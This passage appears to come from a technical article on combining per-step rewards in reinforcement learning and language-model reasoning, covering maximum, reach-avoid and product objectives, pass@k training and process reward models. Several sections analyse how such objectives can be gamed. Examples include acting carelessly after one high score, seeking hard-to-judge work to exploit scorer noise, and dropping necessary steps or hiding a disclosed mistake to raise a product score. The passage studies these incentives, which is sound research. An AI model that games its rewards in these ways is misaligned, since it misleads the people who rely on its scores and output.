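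Giving each idle step a score of 0 would stop the robot from staying at the depot, but a single necessary pause, such as waiting at a red light, would then reduce the whole run's score to 0. It's better to score completion once, at the end. Fan and colleagues do this with a format guard, which gives an answer 0 if a program can't find a final choice in it. The guard amounts to one more score in the minimum, 1 for a finished answer and 0 for an unfinished one.

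The guard would reject the empty replies and the solutions that stop after one correct step. It wouldn't reject an answer guessed after one safe sentence, because it checks only that an answer exists. Rejecting such guesses requires testing whether the work achieved its purpose, so the objective then combines a floor with a goal.

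## The maximum over time, and objectives that combine maximum and minimum

The maximum over time is the natural operator for the goal "do X at least once", because a run's highest step score meets a standard when at least one step does. Suppose each school day scores 1 if the school holds a fire drill and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum over a term is 1 if the school held any drill, and the average of this maximum over runs is the probability of satisfying ◇X. A second drill doesn't raise the school's score, unlike with a bonus for every drill.

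When scores are graded, the maximum suits a search in which only the best result counts. *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of designing a drug, finding the formula that best fits some data and working out a robot's most likely position. A drug-design agent can apply a series of reactions, each of which turns one molecule into another. If the third molecule is excellent and the fourth reaction spoils it, the chemist can still use the third.

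### Learning to maximise the best step

Quah and Quek published the first learning rule for the maximum in 2006, with the swap of averaging and maximising described earlier. Gottipati and colleagues proposed a rule that compares the present score with an expected future value:

$$Q(s,a) = \max\Big\{ r(s,a),\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big] \Big\}.$$

They proved that this equation has one solution, and tested it on a grid of gold mines where an episode lasts 11 moves. The bottom row of the grid gives a higher total than the top row, 27.5 compared with 26.8, but its best mine is worth 6, while the top row includes one worth 9. In ten training runs with each method, ordinary Q-learning always settled on the bottom row and the maximum rule always settled on the top row.

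They also added the rule to PGFS, an existing drug-design method that maximises a discounted sum. The table gives the best molecule each method found in 400,000 training steps. The last three scores are predicted activity against three HIV targets.

| Score | Best starting molecule | Discounted sum | Discounted maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-likeness | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| Solubility in fat (clogP) | 5.51 | 27.22 | **27.60** |
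| Reverse transcriptase | 7.49 | 7.89 | **7.97** |
| Integrase | 6.71 | 7.55 | **7.67** |
| CCR5 | 8.63 | 9.05 | **9.20** |

Gottipati and colleagues claim an improvement on all five scores, but on drug-likeness neither method beat the best starting molecule. The other gains are small, and the best discount factor differed from score to score. Lipinski's rule of five, a common rule of thumb, recommends a clogP of at most 5 for an oral drug, so a molecule at 27.60 is a poor candidate. The sum produced much the same result, so this problem comes from the score rather than from using the maximum.

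The rule of Gottipati and colleagues still averages too early when outcomes are random. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, give an example in which the agent first scores 6 and then chooses between two gambles. One gives 12 or 0 and the other gives 9 or 7, with equal chances in each case. Counting the 6, the expected maximum is 9 for the first gamble and 8 for the second, but the older rule values them at 6 and 8, so an agent using it chooses the wrong gamble.

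Veviurko and colleagues correct this by adding the best score so far, $y$, to the state. After a score of $r$, the memory becomes

$$y' = \frac{\max(r, y)}{\gamma}.$$

Discounting reduces later scores, and the division keeps an old score comparable with them. The resulting Bellman equation provably has exactly one solution, even in random environments. The best action depends on $y$. An agent with no score yet should take the gamble between 9 and 7, while an agent that already has a 6 should take the other.

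Because of the division, the score needed for an improvement rises at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that has scored 0.5 gains nothing from a perfect score of 1 that comes 69 or more steps later, so it has no reason to keep looking for the goal beyond that point.

### Why the maximum can be easier to learn

A maximum can also help an agent learn to reach a goal that it seldom sees. Veviurko and colleagues tested this on a chain of five states, with the last state as the goal. Entering or staying in the goal scores 1, the middle state scores $x$, between 0 and 1, and the others score 0. Each training round updated the estimated value of every action, except that each update for a move into the goal was skipped with probability 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. At the higher probabilities, agents trained on the maximum found the best policy in far fewer rounds than agents trained on the sum.

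To see why, suppose that $x = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the training skips nine in ten updates for the goal. After 20 rounds, the sum's estimate for staying in the middle is 4.39, close to its final value of 5. The estimate for staying at the goal has had about two updates and is only 1.9, far below its final value of 10, so the agent prefers the middle. Under the maximum, a single update gives the goal its final value of 1, which is above 0.5.

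The same difference appeared when an agent steered a ball through a maze in runs of 1,000 steps. Veviurko and colleagues scored cells by their shortest-path distance from the goal, and in some versions scored only every second, third or fourth cell. Agents trained on the maximum learned to reach the goal in every version, but agents trained on the sum often settled in a scoring cell when such cells were far apart. The latter received each score minus 1, so each step spent waiting in a scoring cell reduced their total less than a step across the unscored cells on the way to a better one. An agent that remembers its best score gains nothing by staying in a cell it has already reached. When random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own, the method with memory still solved the maze, while the rule of Gottipati and colleagues gave very inconsistent results.

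In two harder tasks, a robot arm had to push or slide a puck to a target, and the score at each step was the negative of the puck's distance from the target. The TD3 algorithm learned both tasks with the maximum and neither with the sum.

These comparisons changed the discount factor as well as the operator. The sum versions used 0.99, while the maximum versions used 0.995 with TD3 and 0.999 with PPO. A goal 500 steps away keeps 0.7 per cent of its value at 0.99 but 61 per cent at 0.999, so the milder discounting may explain part of the maximum's advantage in the maze. It is less likely to explain the robot arm results, because those runs lasted only 100 steps.

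### The best of several attempts

A designer can also take the maximum over separate attempts at one task. A language model can write several answers to a mathematics problem, and a program can check them. The figure called pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the model solves problem $x$ with probability $p(x)$ per attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - (1 - p(x))^k\big].$$

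To estimate this for one problem from $n$ attempts, of which $c$ are correct, researchers use

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts that contain a correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 16 and $k = 8$, the estimate is 0.767. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, extend it to graded scores, where the figure is called max@k, by averaging the highest score over all such groups. For four attempts that score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the six possible pairs have an average maximum of 0.733.

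Training on this figure requires a rule for sharing credit among the attempts. If every member of a successful group gets credit, wrong answers are rewarded when another answer in the group is correct, which *RSPO* (2025) calls hitchhiking. In the example with 2 correct answers out of 16, each correct answer would get 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.37. Walder and Karkhanis therefore credit each attempt only with how much it raises its group's maximum. Wrong answers then get 0 and the two correct ones get 0.27 each. If 8 of the 16 were correct, each would get only 0.0006, because the others would almost always have succeeded without it. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) describes the same effect as weighting each ordinary update by how often the other attempts fail. These credits are never negative, so their average is above zero, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K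 Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator with an expected value of zero to make training more stable.

Walder and Karkhanis trained two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, to maximize either the score of a single attempt or the best score in eight attempts. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems solved in one attempt and in sixteen. The puzzles come from an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual reasoning tasks.

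| Model and task | One attempt, trained for 1 | One attempt, trained for 8 | 16 attempts, trained for 1 | 16 attempts, trained for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, mathematics | **22.2** | 20.7 | 42.6 | **48.4** |
| Llama, mathematics | **51.2** | 48.6 | 56.8 | **61.9** |
| Gemma, programming | **37.7** | 35.8 | 61.0 | **71.9** |
| Llama, programming | **67.4** | 63.6 | 72.8 | **79.3** |
| Gemma, puzzles | 2.0 | **26.7** | 8.2 | **44.5** |
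| Llama, puzzles | 3.3 | **29.7** | 8.0 | **43.1** |

On mathematics and programming, training for eight attempts lowered single-attempt accuracy by 1.5 to 3.8 points. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for four attempts. On the puzzles, ordinary training stalled, while training for eight attempts greatly improved both single-attempt and eight-attempt accuracy, probably because it made the model explore more. In another experiment, Walder and Karkhanis trained for the best of eight attempts during the first 1,500 steps and then for a single attempt. This preserved a gain in accuracy over several attempts without lowering single-attempt accuracy.

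The loss of single-attempt accuracy is puzzling at first, because on any one problem, a higher chance of success in one attempt also means a higher chance in eight. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trace it to conflicts between problems. Training for the best of $k$ multiplies the ordinary update for each problem by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

With $k = 8$, this weight is 3.8 for a problem that the model solves 10% of the time and less than one millionth for a problem that it solves 90% of the time. If learning the hard problem makes the model worse at the easy one, the objective barely penalizes the decline.

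Suppose an update raises success on a hard problem from 0.05 to 0.10 and lowers it on an easy problem from 0.95 to 0.85. Average accuracy on one attempt falls from 0.50 to 0.475, but average pass@8 rises from 0.67 to 0.78. Barakat and colleagues measured this conflict while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for the best of eight attempts. Over five runs, pass@8 rose by an average of 1.65 points, while single-attempt accuracy fell by 2.40. The updates that would improve the two figures pointed in conflicting directions at the first checkpoint and still did at the end of training.

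Best-of-$k$ training can also preserve variety. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reviews evidence that reinforcement learning consistently makes a model's answers less varied, even on problems it hasn't solved yet. Walder and Karkhanis found that a larger $k$ kept outputs more varied and led the model to solve more of the training problems at least once. But the objective rewards variety only when it helps the model get at least one correct answer, so a model that always gives the same correct proof has a perfect pass@k.

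For the same reason, pass@k is a poor measure of variety. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, 2026) compared two ways of training a small model on school mathematics. The model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, produced correct solutions that were 15 per cent less varied in wording than the other model's. Single-attempt accuracy was the only pass@k figure that clearly separated the two models, and it was higher for the GRPO model.

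### One good step excuses the rest

Under a maximum, an agent that has achieved a high score has no reason to behave well afterwards. A courier robot that delivers one parcel perfectly and discards the other three has a maximum of 1.0, which is higher than the 0.95 of a robot that scores 0.95 on all four. The minimum can also leave an agent with nothing to gain, but only after a bad step. Under the maximum, an agent can deliberately reach that point by doing one thing well at the start.

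Low rewards before the highest one don't affect the maximum either. In the gold-mine grid, the middle row separates the top from the bottom, and most of its cells give a reward of −8. An agent can collect gold along the bottom row, cross the middle row at the end and reach the 9 on its eleventh move. An agent that takes the top row reaches the 9 on the same move, so the two routes tie under the maximum, although crossing reduces the total from 26.8 to 19.6. Gottipati and colleagues report that agents trained with the maximum rule had lower totals early in training, and attribute this to agents accepting the −8 to get to the 9.

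The maximum also favors erratic behavior. Suppose a robot has 20 deliveries to make and can either score 0.8 on each or use a reckless method that scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The reckless method averages only 0.1, but its expected maximum is $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$, which is higher than the reliable method's 0.8. Favoring erratic behavior is appropriate in a molecule search, where a failed candidate does little harm, but not when failed deliveries harm their recipients.

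Best-of-$k$ training creates the same preference. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a score that rises as the agent approaches an edge and drops to 0 beyond it. As $k$ grows, the best policy aims closer to the edge and more of its attempts go over. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can be discarded, but discarding an attempt that deleted someone's files doesn't restore the files.

The highest-scoring step is often the one whose score is most overestimated. Suppose an inspector scores ten deliveries, each with an error of +0.3 or −0.3, equally likely. Nine deliveries are truly worth 0.5 and one is worth 0.7. Half the time, the good delivery gets 1.0 and comes first. The rest of the time it gets 0.4, and an ordinary delivery almost always comes first with 0.8. The highest score therefore averages 0.90, although the delivery that earned it is worth only 0.60 on average. Adding more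 ordinary deliveries would make a lucky score still more likely without helping the recipients.

An agent can use this by seeking out work that is hard to judge. If the inspector scored ten easy-to-judge deliveries without error, and each was worth 0.7, the maximum score would be 0.7. Ten hard-to-judge deliveries worth 0.5 each, scored with errors of 0.3, would almost always have a maximum score of 0.8.

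Automatic checkers have the same weakness when they judge many attempts. If a checker wrongly accepts 2 per cent of bad answers, it will accept at least one of 16 bad answers 28 per cent of the time. A second, independent check of the winner removes most of the error. In drug design, chemists can restrict the search to molecules similar to those used to fit the predictor, because its scores are more reliable for them. Gottipati and colleagues applied this restriction to the 100 best molecules from each method. The maximum still led on all three HIV targets, so unreliable predictions probably don't explain that result.

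### Reaching a goal and staying safe until then

Combining the maximum with the minimum removes the licence to behave badly on the way to the goal. Let $g_t$ be a goal score that is positive when the agent is at the goal, and let $h_t$ be a safety margin that is negative when it has failed. The reach-avoid objective is

$$\max_t\ \min\Big\{ g_t,\ \min_{u \le t} h_u \Big\}.$$

The combined objective is positive if, at some step, the agent is at the goal and has been safe at every step so far. The "until" operator in temporal logic expresses the same kind of requirement.

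Suppose a boat has to enter a harbour without running aground. The goal score is how far the boat is inside the harbour wall, in boat lengths, and the safety margin is the depth of water under the keel, in metres.

| Step | Goal score | Safety margin | Lowest margin so far | Smaller of goal score and lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 6 | 6 | −8 |
| 2 | −4 | 3 | 3 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
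| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| 5 | 9 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The result is 2, so the boat succeeds, even though the falling tide grounds it at step 5. If the margins at steps 2 and 5 were swapped, the boat would hit the bottom on its way in and the result would be −3. The result therefore depends on the order of the margins, unlike the plain maximum or the plain minimum.

A harbour master who also cares about what happens after arrival can instead use the smaller of the best goal score and the lowest margin in the whole run. For the run in the table, this gives min(9, −3) = −3. This objective requires the boat to reach the harbour and never run aground.

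An agent in a deterministic environment can compute the reach-avoid value one step at a time:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ h(s),\ \max\big\{ g(s),\ \max_a V(s') \big\} \Big\}.$$

Applied backward from the last row of the table, this gives −3 there and 2 at every earlier step. It needs no memory of past margins, because $h(s)$ caps whatever comes later.

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a discounted version of the reach-avoid objective for learning algorithms. They tested it on a moving particle, a simple car, a lunar lander and a game between an attacker and a defender. For the particle, they compared it with a discounted sum that gave a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for failure. They argue that the reach-avoid policy generalises better because it optimises the correct objective whatever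 the layout.

With a discounted sum, the penalty needed to keep the agent out of a hazard depends on the layout, because it has to outweigh the gain from any shortcut. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. A safe route takes 40 steps, while a shortcut takes 10 and passes through a hazard at step 5. The agent takes the shortcut if the penalty is below about 0.61. A longer safe route would require a larger penalty, but the reach-avoid value of the shortcut is negative in any layout.

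A boat can satisfy this objective by crossing the harbour at full speed, since one step inside is enough, so the goal score should also require the boat to stop. Maximising the objective also favours a wider margin, which can send the boat on a long detour through deep water. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that any policy whose value is on the successful side of zero already solves the task. Its method searches among those policies for one that minimises another quantity, such as fuel use.

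The value is harder to interpret when outcomes are random. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to derive a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely. Discounting multiplies the bound by $\gamma^T$ for a success that takes $T$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 300 steps, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.05, so the bound could be very low even for a policy that always succeeds. The method includes a correction for this.

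### Capping a task's value at its safety value

Many tasks have no single goal. A walking robot, for example, should cover as much ground as it can without falling. The unified Bellman operator that Rao and colleagues published in October 2026 keeps a sum for the task and uses a minimum to limit it. Leaving out the opponent that disturbs the robot, the equation is

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, h\} + \gamma \min\Big\{ r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],\ Y(s,a) \Big\},$$

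where $r$ is the task score, $h$ the safety margin and $Y$ the safety value of the agent's current policy.

Suppose one action has a task value of 80 and a safety value of −20, while another has a task value of 30 and a safety value of 60. The cap reduces the first action's task value to about −20 and leaves the second's at about 30, so the agent takes the safe action. A higher task value can't compensate for a negative safety value under the cap, although it could if the designer added the two.

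The cap can also bind when the agent is safe. If every safe action has a task value above its safety value, the agent compares safety values and ignores the task. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the safety margin by a large number $K$. Their sufficient value is

$$K^* = \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest task score and $\delta$ is the smallest safety value that any of the safe policies has in the region where safety is possible. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the multiplier is 1,010. It grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 0.

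The agent has to learn $Q$ and $Y$ together, although each depends on the other. A small change in $Q$ can switch the policy and make $Y$ jump, so the analysis assumes that the agent updates $Y$ much faster than $Q$. It also assumes finitely many states and actions, and that the learned safety values are clearly negative for actions that could lead out of the safe region. Under these conditions, Rao and colleagues prove that a safe policy stays safe as learning continues and that the agent approaches the best task performance available to safe policies. However, the proof applies only once learning has come close to a safe policy. It doesn't guarantee that training from an arbitrary start will reach that point, or that the agent will be safe before then.

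They tested a neural-network version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated robot tasks with an opponent trained to cause failures. Each result covers 1,500 test runs from five training seeds. The average violation cost was at most 0.03 on every task. JointSAC also outscored a conventional safety filter on ten of the tasks. On a hopping robot, for example, JointSAC scored 3,267, while the filter scored 1,170 with no violations.

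JointSAC had a higher task score than all four alternatives on six of the 11 tasks. On four of the other five, the methods that scored higher had more violations. On one walking task, a method that penalises average violations scored 3,963 with a violation cost of 0.25, while JointSAC scored 2,870 with a violation cost of 0.00.

The proof's assumptions don't hold for neural networks, so these results are evidence of safe behavior in the tests, not a guarantee. Rao and colleagues also note that a large $K$ can make training numerically unstable, and they set it as high as training allowed. Their method requires an agent that observes the whole state and a well-defined safety margin, which they acknowledge is often hard to specify outside a simulator.

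## Multiplying step scores

A minimum or a maximum keeps one step's score and ignores the rest. A product uses every score, but one very bad step can still ruin the result. It is the natural operator when each score is the probability that a step is sound, given that every earlier step was. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a whole run of $n$ steps is sound is then

$$r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n .$$

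Small risks build up quickly. If each step has a 0.99 chance of success, multiplying the chances gives a 0.90 chance that every step succeeds in a run of 10 and a 0.37 chance in a run of 100.

Each step's score must be the probability that the step is sound given that the earlier steps are sound. Suppose each of two steps is sound 90 per cent of the time overall. The chance that both are sound is 0.9 if they always fail together and 0.8 if they never do. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.81, which is right only if the errors are independent.

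For scores between 0 and 1, the product lies between a figure based on the sum and the minimum:

$$1 - \sum_t (1 - r_t)\ \le\ \prod_t r_t\ \le\ \min_t r_t .$$

The figure on the left subtracts every step's shortfall from 1, so it ranks runs of equal length as the sum does. For the courier's run C, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, that figure is 0.1, the product is 0.29 and the lowest score is 0.4. Raising the 0.4 by 0.1 adds 0.073 to the product, while raising one of the 0.9s by 0.1 adds 0.032. Good steps can therefore partly make up for a weak one, unless the weak step scores zero, which makes the whole product zero.

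A bad step also leaves the agent with something to lose. After a first delivery that scores 0.3, three deliveries at 0.9 give a product of 0.219 and three at 0.3 give 0.008. The minimum is 0.3 in both cases. If all scores are positive, the agent doesn't even need a running memory to choose well, because the product so far multiplies the value of every continuation by the same number. The Bellman equation becomes

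$$V(s) = \max_a\, r(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

with a value of 1 at the end of the run.

With binary scores, the product equals the minimum, so it can encode "never do X". It can also encode "do X at least once". If $x_t$ is 1 when the agent does X and 0 otherwise, then $1 - \prod_t (1 - x_t)$ is 1 when X happens at any step. When the scores are probabilities of avoiding catastrophe, the product ranks policies by their overall safety, though the ferry company must still add its limit as a threshold. The product can't encode "at most three speeding offences", because if each offence scores 0.5, the fourth halves the product just as the first did.

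### Negative scores and scores above 1

Two negative scores multiply to a positive one. A robot that scores −0.9 on two deliveries gets 0.81, the same as a robot that scores 0.9 on both. After one negative score, the agent's best plan is the one that makes the product of its remaining scores as low as possible, which would otherwise be its worst plan.

Designers can shift the scores to prevent this. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which ranks chains of reasoning about images, turns each score $R$ between −1 and 1 into $\epsilon + (R+1)/2$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the result above zero. But a shift can change how the product ranks runs, even runs of equal length. A run with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36, the same as a run that scores 0.6 twice. Adding 1 to every score puts the first run ahead, 2.66 to 2.56.

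Each further step lowers the product if its score is below 1 and raises it if its score is above 1, so longer runs score higher when every step scores 1.05, and 100 such steps give 131.5. Changing the units can therefore change which run scores higher. One step at 0.9 gives a higher product than two steps at 0.9, which give 0.81, but if the designer doubles every score, the single step gives 1.8 and the two steps give 3.24.

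### How hard a product is to optimise

*Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studies the mean of the product when scores can be any positive fractions. It begins with Markov chains, which are decision processes without choices.

Endless runs cause the main difficulty. In a part of the chain that the run never leaves, the product shrinks to 0 if the average logarithm of the scores is negative and grows without limit if it is positive. Finding the sign of this average exactly means comparing two products of whole numbers raised to powers. The exponents can make these products too large for a computer to write out, and nobody has proved that a polynomial-time method for comparing them exists. One would exist if either of two conjectures in number theory is true.

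An algorithm can calculate the mean for a chain in polynomial time if it gets an instant answer to each such comparison. Without those instant answers, Baier and colleagues prove only that polynomial memory is enough, both for chains and for the best value in a decision process. Standard additive objectives need only polynomial time. The product also needs only polynomial time if every policy is certain to reach a state that it can't leave, as in a task that always ends.

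Even then, the mean can be infinite. Suppose a state scores 3 and the run leaves it with probability 1/2 at each step, after which every score is 1. The run visits the state twice on average, so the state adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the mean of a sum. For the product, the chance of exactly $i$ visits is $(1/2)^i$ and the result is $3^i$, so the mean is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^i 3^i = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 1.5^i = \infty .$$

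Long stays are rare, but the product grows faster than their probability shrinks. The mean of a sum can't diverge this way, because a state that the run visits only finitely often adds a finite amount to it.

Chance also rules out the shortcut of adding logarithms, which works in deterministic systems. In another of the paper's examples, action b leads to a single score of 4. Action a leads to a state that scores 2, where the run stays for another step with probability 2/5 and otherwise ends. The mean product under a is

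$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^i \cdot \tfrac{3}{5} \cdot \left(\tfrac{2}{5}\right)^{i-1} = 6,$$

so a beats b by 6 to 4. In logarithms to base 2, each visit under a is worth 1 and there are 5/3 visits on average, while b is worth 2. An agent that maximises the mean logarithm therefore chooses b. Action a gives less than 4 in 60 per cent of runs and more than 4 in only 16 per cent.

### The mean and the typical run

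The gap between the mean and the typical result widens as runs get longer. Baier and colleagues describe a plant population that grows by 30 per cent in a good year and shrinks by 25 per cent in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally likely, so the mean yearly factor is 1.025, and after 100 years the mean population is $1.025^{100} \approx 11.8$ times its starting size. But one good year and one bad year together multiply the population by 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975, so a typical run, with 50 of each, ends at $0.975^{50} \approx 0.28$ times its starting size.

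The population shrinks in 69 per cent of runs. Fewer than one run in ten reaches the mean, and those runs account for over nine-tenths of it. An agent that maximises the mean would choose this population over one that grows by a steady 1 per cent a year, because the steady population reaches only 2.7 times its starting size, which is lower than the mean. But the steady population ends up larger in 82 per cent of runs.

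Baier and colleagues give the plant population a value of 0 over an endless run, because they take the limit of each run before averaging, and almost every run goes to 0. Averaging across runs after each finite number of years instead gives a figure that grows without bound as the years increase.

Gamblers and economists have long argued over what to maximise. In 1956, John Kelly proposed staking the fraction of one's wealth that maximises its expected logarithm, which also maximises its long-run growth rate. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) supports maximising growth with the example of a gamble that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Mean wealth rises by 5 per cent a round, but a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so anyone who keeps staking everything will almost certainly lose about 5 per cent a round in the long run. Under Kelly's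 rule, the gambler would stake a quarter of their wealth each time, and it would grow by about 0.6 per cent a round in the long run.

Supporters of this view call it ergodicity economics. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) argues that the way wealth changes determines what to maximise. This is the expected change in wealth if gains add up, and the expected growth rate if they multiply. In the second case, the logarithm comes from the way wealth grows, whereas Daniel Bernoulli explained it in the eighteenth century by how people value money.

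*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) says that Peters, a leading proponent, never defines the economic problem he wants to solve. It interprets the theory as prescribing that people maximise the geometric growth rate. On that reading, some of the dispute is about interpretation, because the 2018 paper shows that a growth-rate maximiser behaves the same as a conventional agent with logarithmic utility when gains multiply. The two sides disagree about whether other attitudes are reasonable. Someone who will face the gamble only once, or who values every pound equally, can accept it without making an arithmetic mistake. The near-certainty of a long-run loss doesn't determine how much weight to give a rare, enormous gain.

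Whether to maximise the mean product or its mean logarithm depends on what the product measures. If each score is the probability that a step is sound, the mean product is the overall probability of a sound run, and maximising the mean logarithm can favour a policy with a lower probability. Suppose policy A's runs have products of 1 and 0.01 with equal chances, while policy B's always have 0.4. A produces a sound run 50.5 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, but B has the higher mean logarithm. If a policy has any chance of a zero product, its mean logarithm is minus infinity, however good its other runs are.

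If the product measures something that compounds, such as a population, the growth rate predicts the outcome of a single long run better than the mean does. The mean is more useful to an owner who can pool a very large number of independent runs. For example, the combined size of 100,000 separate populations after a century would probably be close to 11.8 times its starting value.

### Scoring chains of reasoning

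Researchers multiply step scores to choose among a language model's finished solutions. A scorer rates each step, as in PURE, but researchers don't use the product to train the model.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) trained a scorer to judge after each step whether all the steps so far were correct, so the last score covers the whole solution. Multiplying these scores would count the chance of an early mistake several times. If the scores are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the estimated chance that the solution is correct is 0.8, but their product is 0.61.

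In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct and computed it as the product of the step probabilities. They trained the scorer on human labels only up to the first mistake in each solution. It therefore learned to estimate the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, which is the quantity the chain rule multiplies.

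For each of 500 test problems, their scorer chose among 1,860 solutions. It chose a correct answer 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for a scorer trained on whole solutions and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote. The choice between product and minimum hardly mattered:

| Treatment of steps labelled "neutral" | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| As correct | **78.2** | 77.6 |
| As incorrect | 77.4 | **77.8** |

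A difference of 0.6 points is three problems out of 500. Lightman and colleagues also noted that the product slightly disadvantages solutions with more steps.

Because human labels are expensive, later researchers often used Monte Carlo labels. A model completes each partial solution several times, and the label is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer. The resulting scores are forecasts of eventual success, so their product isn't the probability of any particular event. If a solution's forecasts are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, their product is 0.315, even though the final forecast is certain success.

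Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, compared ten rules for combining step scores, using scorers trained with Monte Carlo labels. The product and the minimum did much worse than the maximum and the sum of log odds. A smaller experiment on school mathematics shows how much the labels matter. One version used the share of successful completions as the label, and the other used 1 if any completion succeeded and 0 otherwise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models.

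| Label | Rule | Llemma | MetaMath Llemma | MetaMath Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successes | Maximum | **54.7** | **72.4** | **80.3** |
| Share of successes | Minimum | 51.2 | 70.1 | 77.8 |
| Any success | Maximum | 50.2 | 68.9 | 78.1 |
| Any success | Minimum | 52.4 | 70.8 | 79.2 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to errors in the labels. The model that completes a partial solution often fails even when the solution is sound so far, so the share of successful completions understates how good a step is. This hurts rules that focus on low scores. The second label overstates how good a step is, because one lucky completion is enough for the step to count as good.

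Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, also found that the best method depended on the labels. The last step's score worked better than the product or minimum with Monte Carlo labels, but worse than either with labels from people or from a language model acting as a judge.

Their results also suggest that final answers are a poor test of a scorer. When the product was used to choose among eight solutions, the human-labelled scorer averaged 64.9 per cent correct and the Monte Carlo scorer 65.5 per cent, both below the 66.2 per cent of a majority vote. But the human-labelled scorer was much better at finding the first mistake in a solution, with an accuracy score (F1) of 56.5 against the Monte Carlo scorer's 40.2.

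Recent papers still use different rules. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies step scores when the scorer classifies steps as right or wrong, and takes the minimum when the scorer uses another scale. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step's score, while *TrajSelector* (2025) uses the mean. Gadetsky and colleagues compared the last step with the product on three models. The averages were 40.7, 24.7 and 42.1 with the last step, and 40.6, 23.7 and 42.1 with the product. In *Grounding the Score*, the geometric mean was best or nearly best among five rules.

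How a program uses the combined scores may matter as much as the rule that produces them. *SCAN* (2025) added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. This got better results than choosing the solution with the highest minimum step score.

### Finishing early, leaving steps out and gambling

When scores are below 1, each extra step lowers the product, so an agent can raise it by doing less. Ten deliveries scoring 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, one has 0.95, and a run with no deliveries has 1, the highest possible result. The minimum also favours inaction, but an extra step lowers it only if that step has the worst score so far. An agent can also merge steps so that there are fewer scores to multiply.

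The same effect discourages steps that are useful but hard to get right. If an accountant's disclosure of a mistake scores 0.6, including that step lowers the product by 40 per cent, so she scores higher by keeping quiet. A checking step that scores 0.8 is worth including only if it raises the product of the other scores by at least a quarter.

A good scorer could prevent this by lowering the later scores when a necessary step is missing. The product of the remaining scores would have to fall by 30 per cent to cancel the gain from deleting a step that scored 0.7. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether scorers do this well enough, using pools of 32 solutions to mathematics problems. In each pool, it deleted a necessary step from one solution, left the final answer unchanged and rescored the shortened solution. The shortened solution then replaced another solution in the pool.

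The experiment covered seven scorers and two sets of problems. In all 14 combinations, the deletion changed the chosen solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The gap was statistically significant in 11 of them. When the replacement left both rules' original choices in place, every change was a switch to the shortened solution. The product was also less stable than the minimum, by 10.1 points, and the last step's score, by 12.7 points.

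The size of the effect depended on the scorer. It was 26.7 points in one combination but only 1 to 2 points for a scorer from Qwen. On the original pools, that scorer was about equally accurate under both rules. It got 447 of 500 school problems right with either the product or the geometric mean, and 372 and 369 of 500 harder ones, respectively. Zheng edited existing solutions and didn't train a model, so the results show that leaving out a step can raise a solution's score, but not that an agent would learn to do it.

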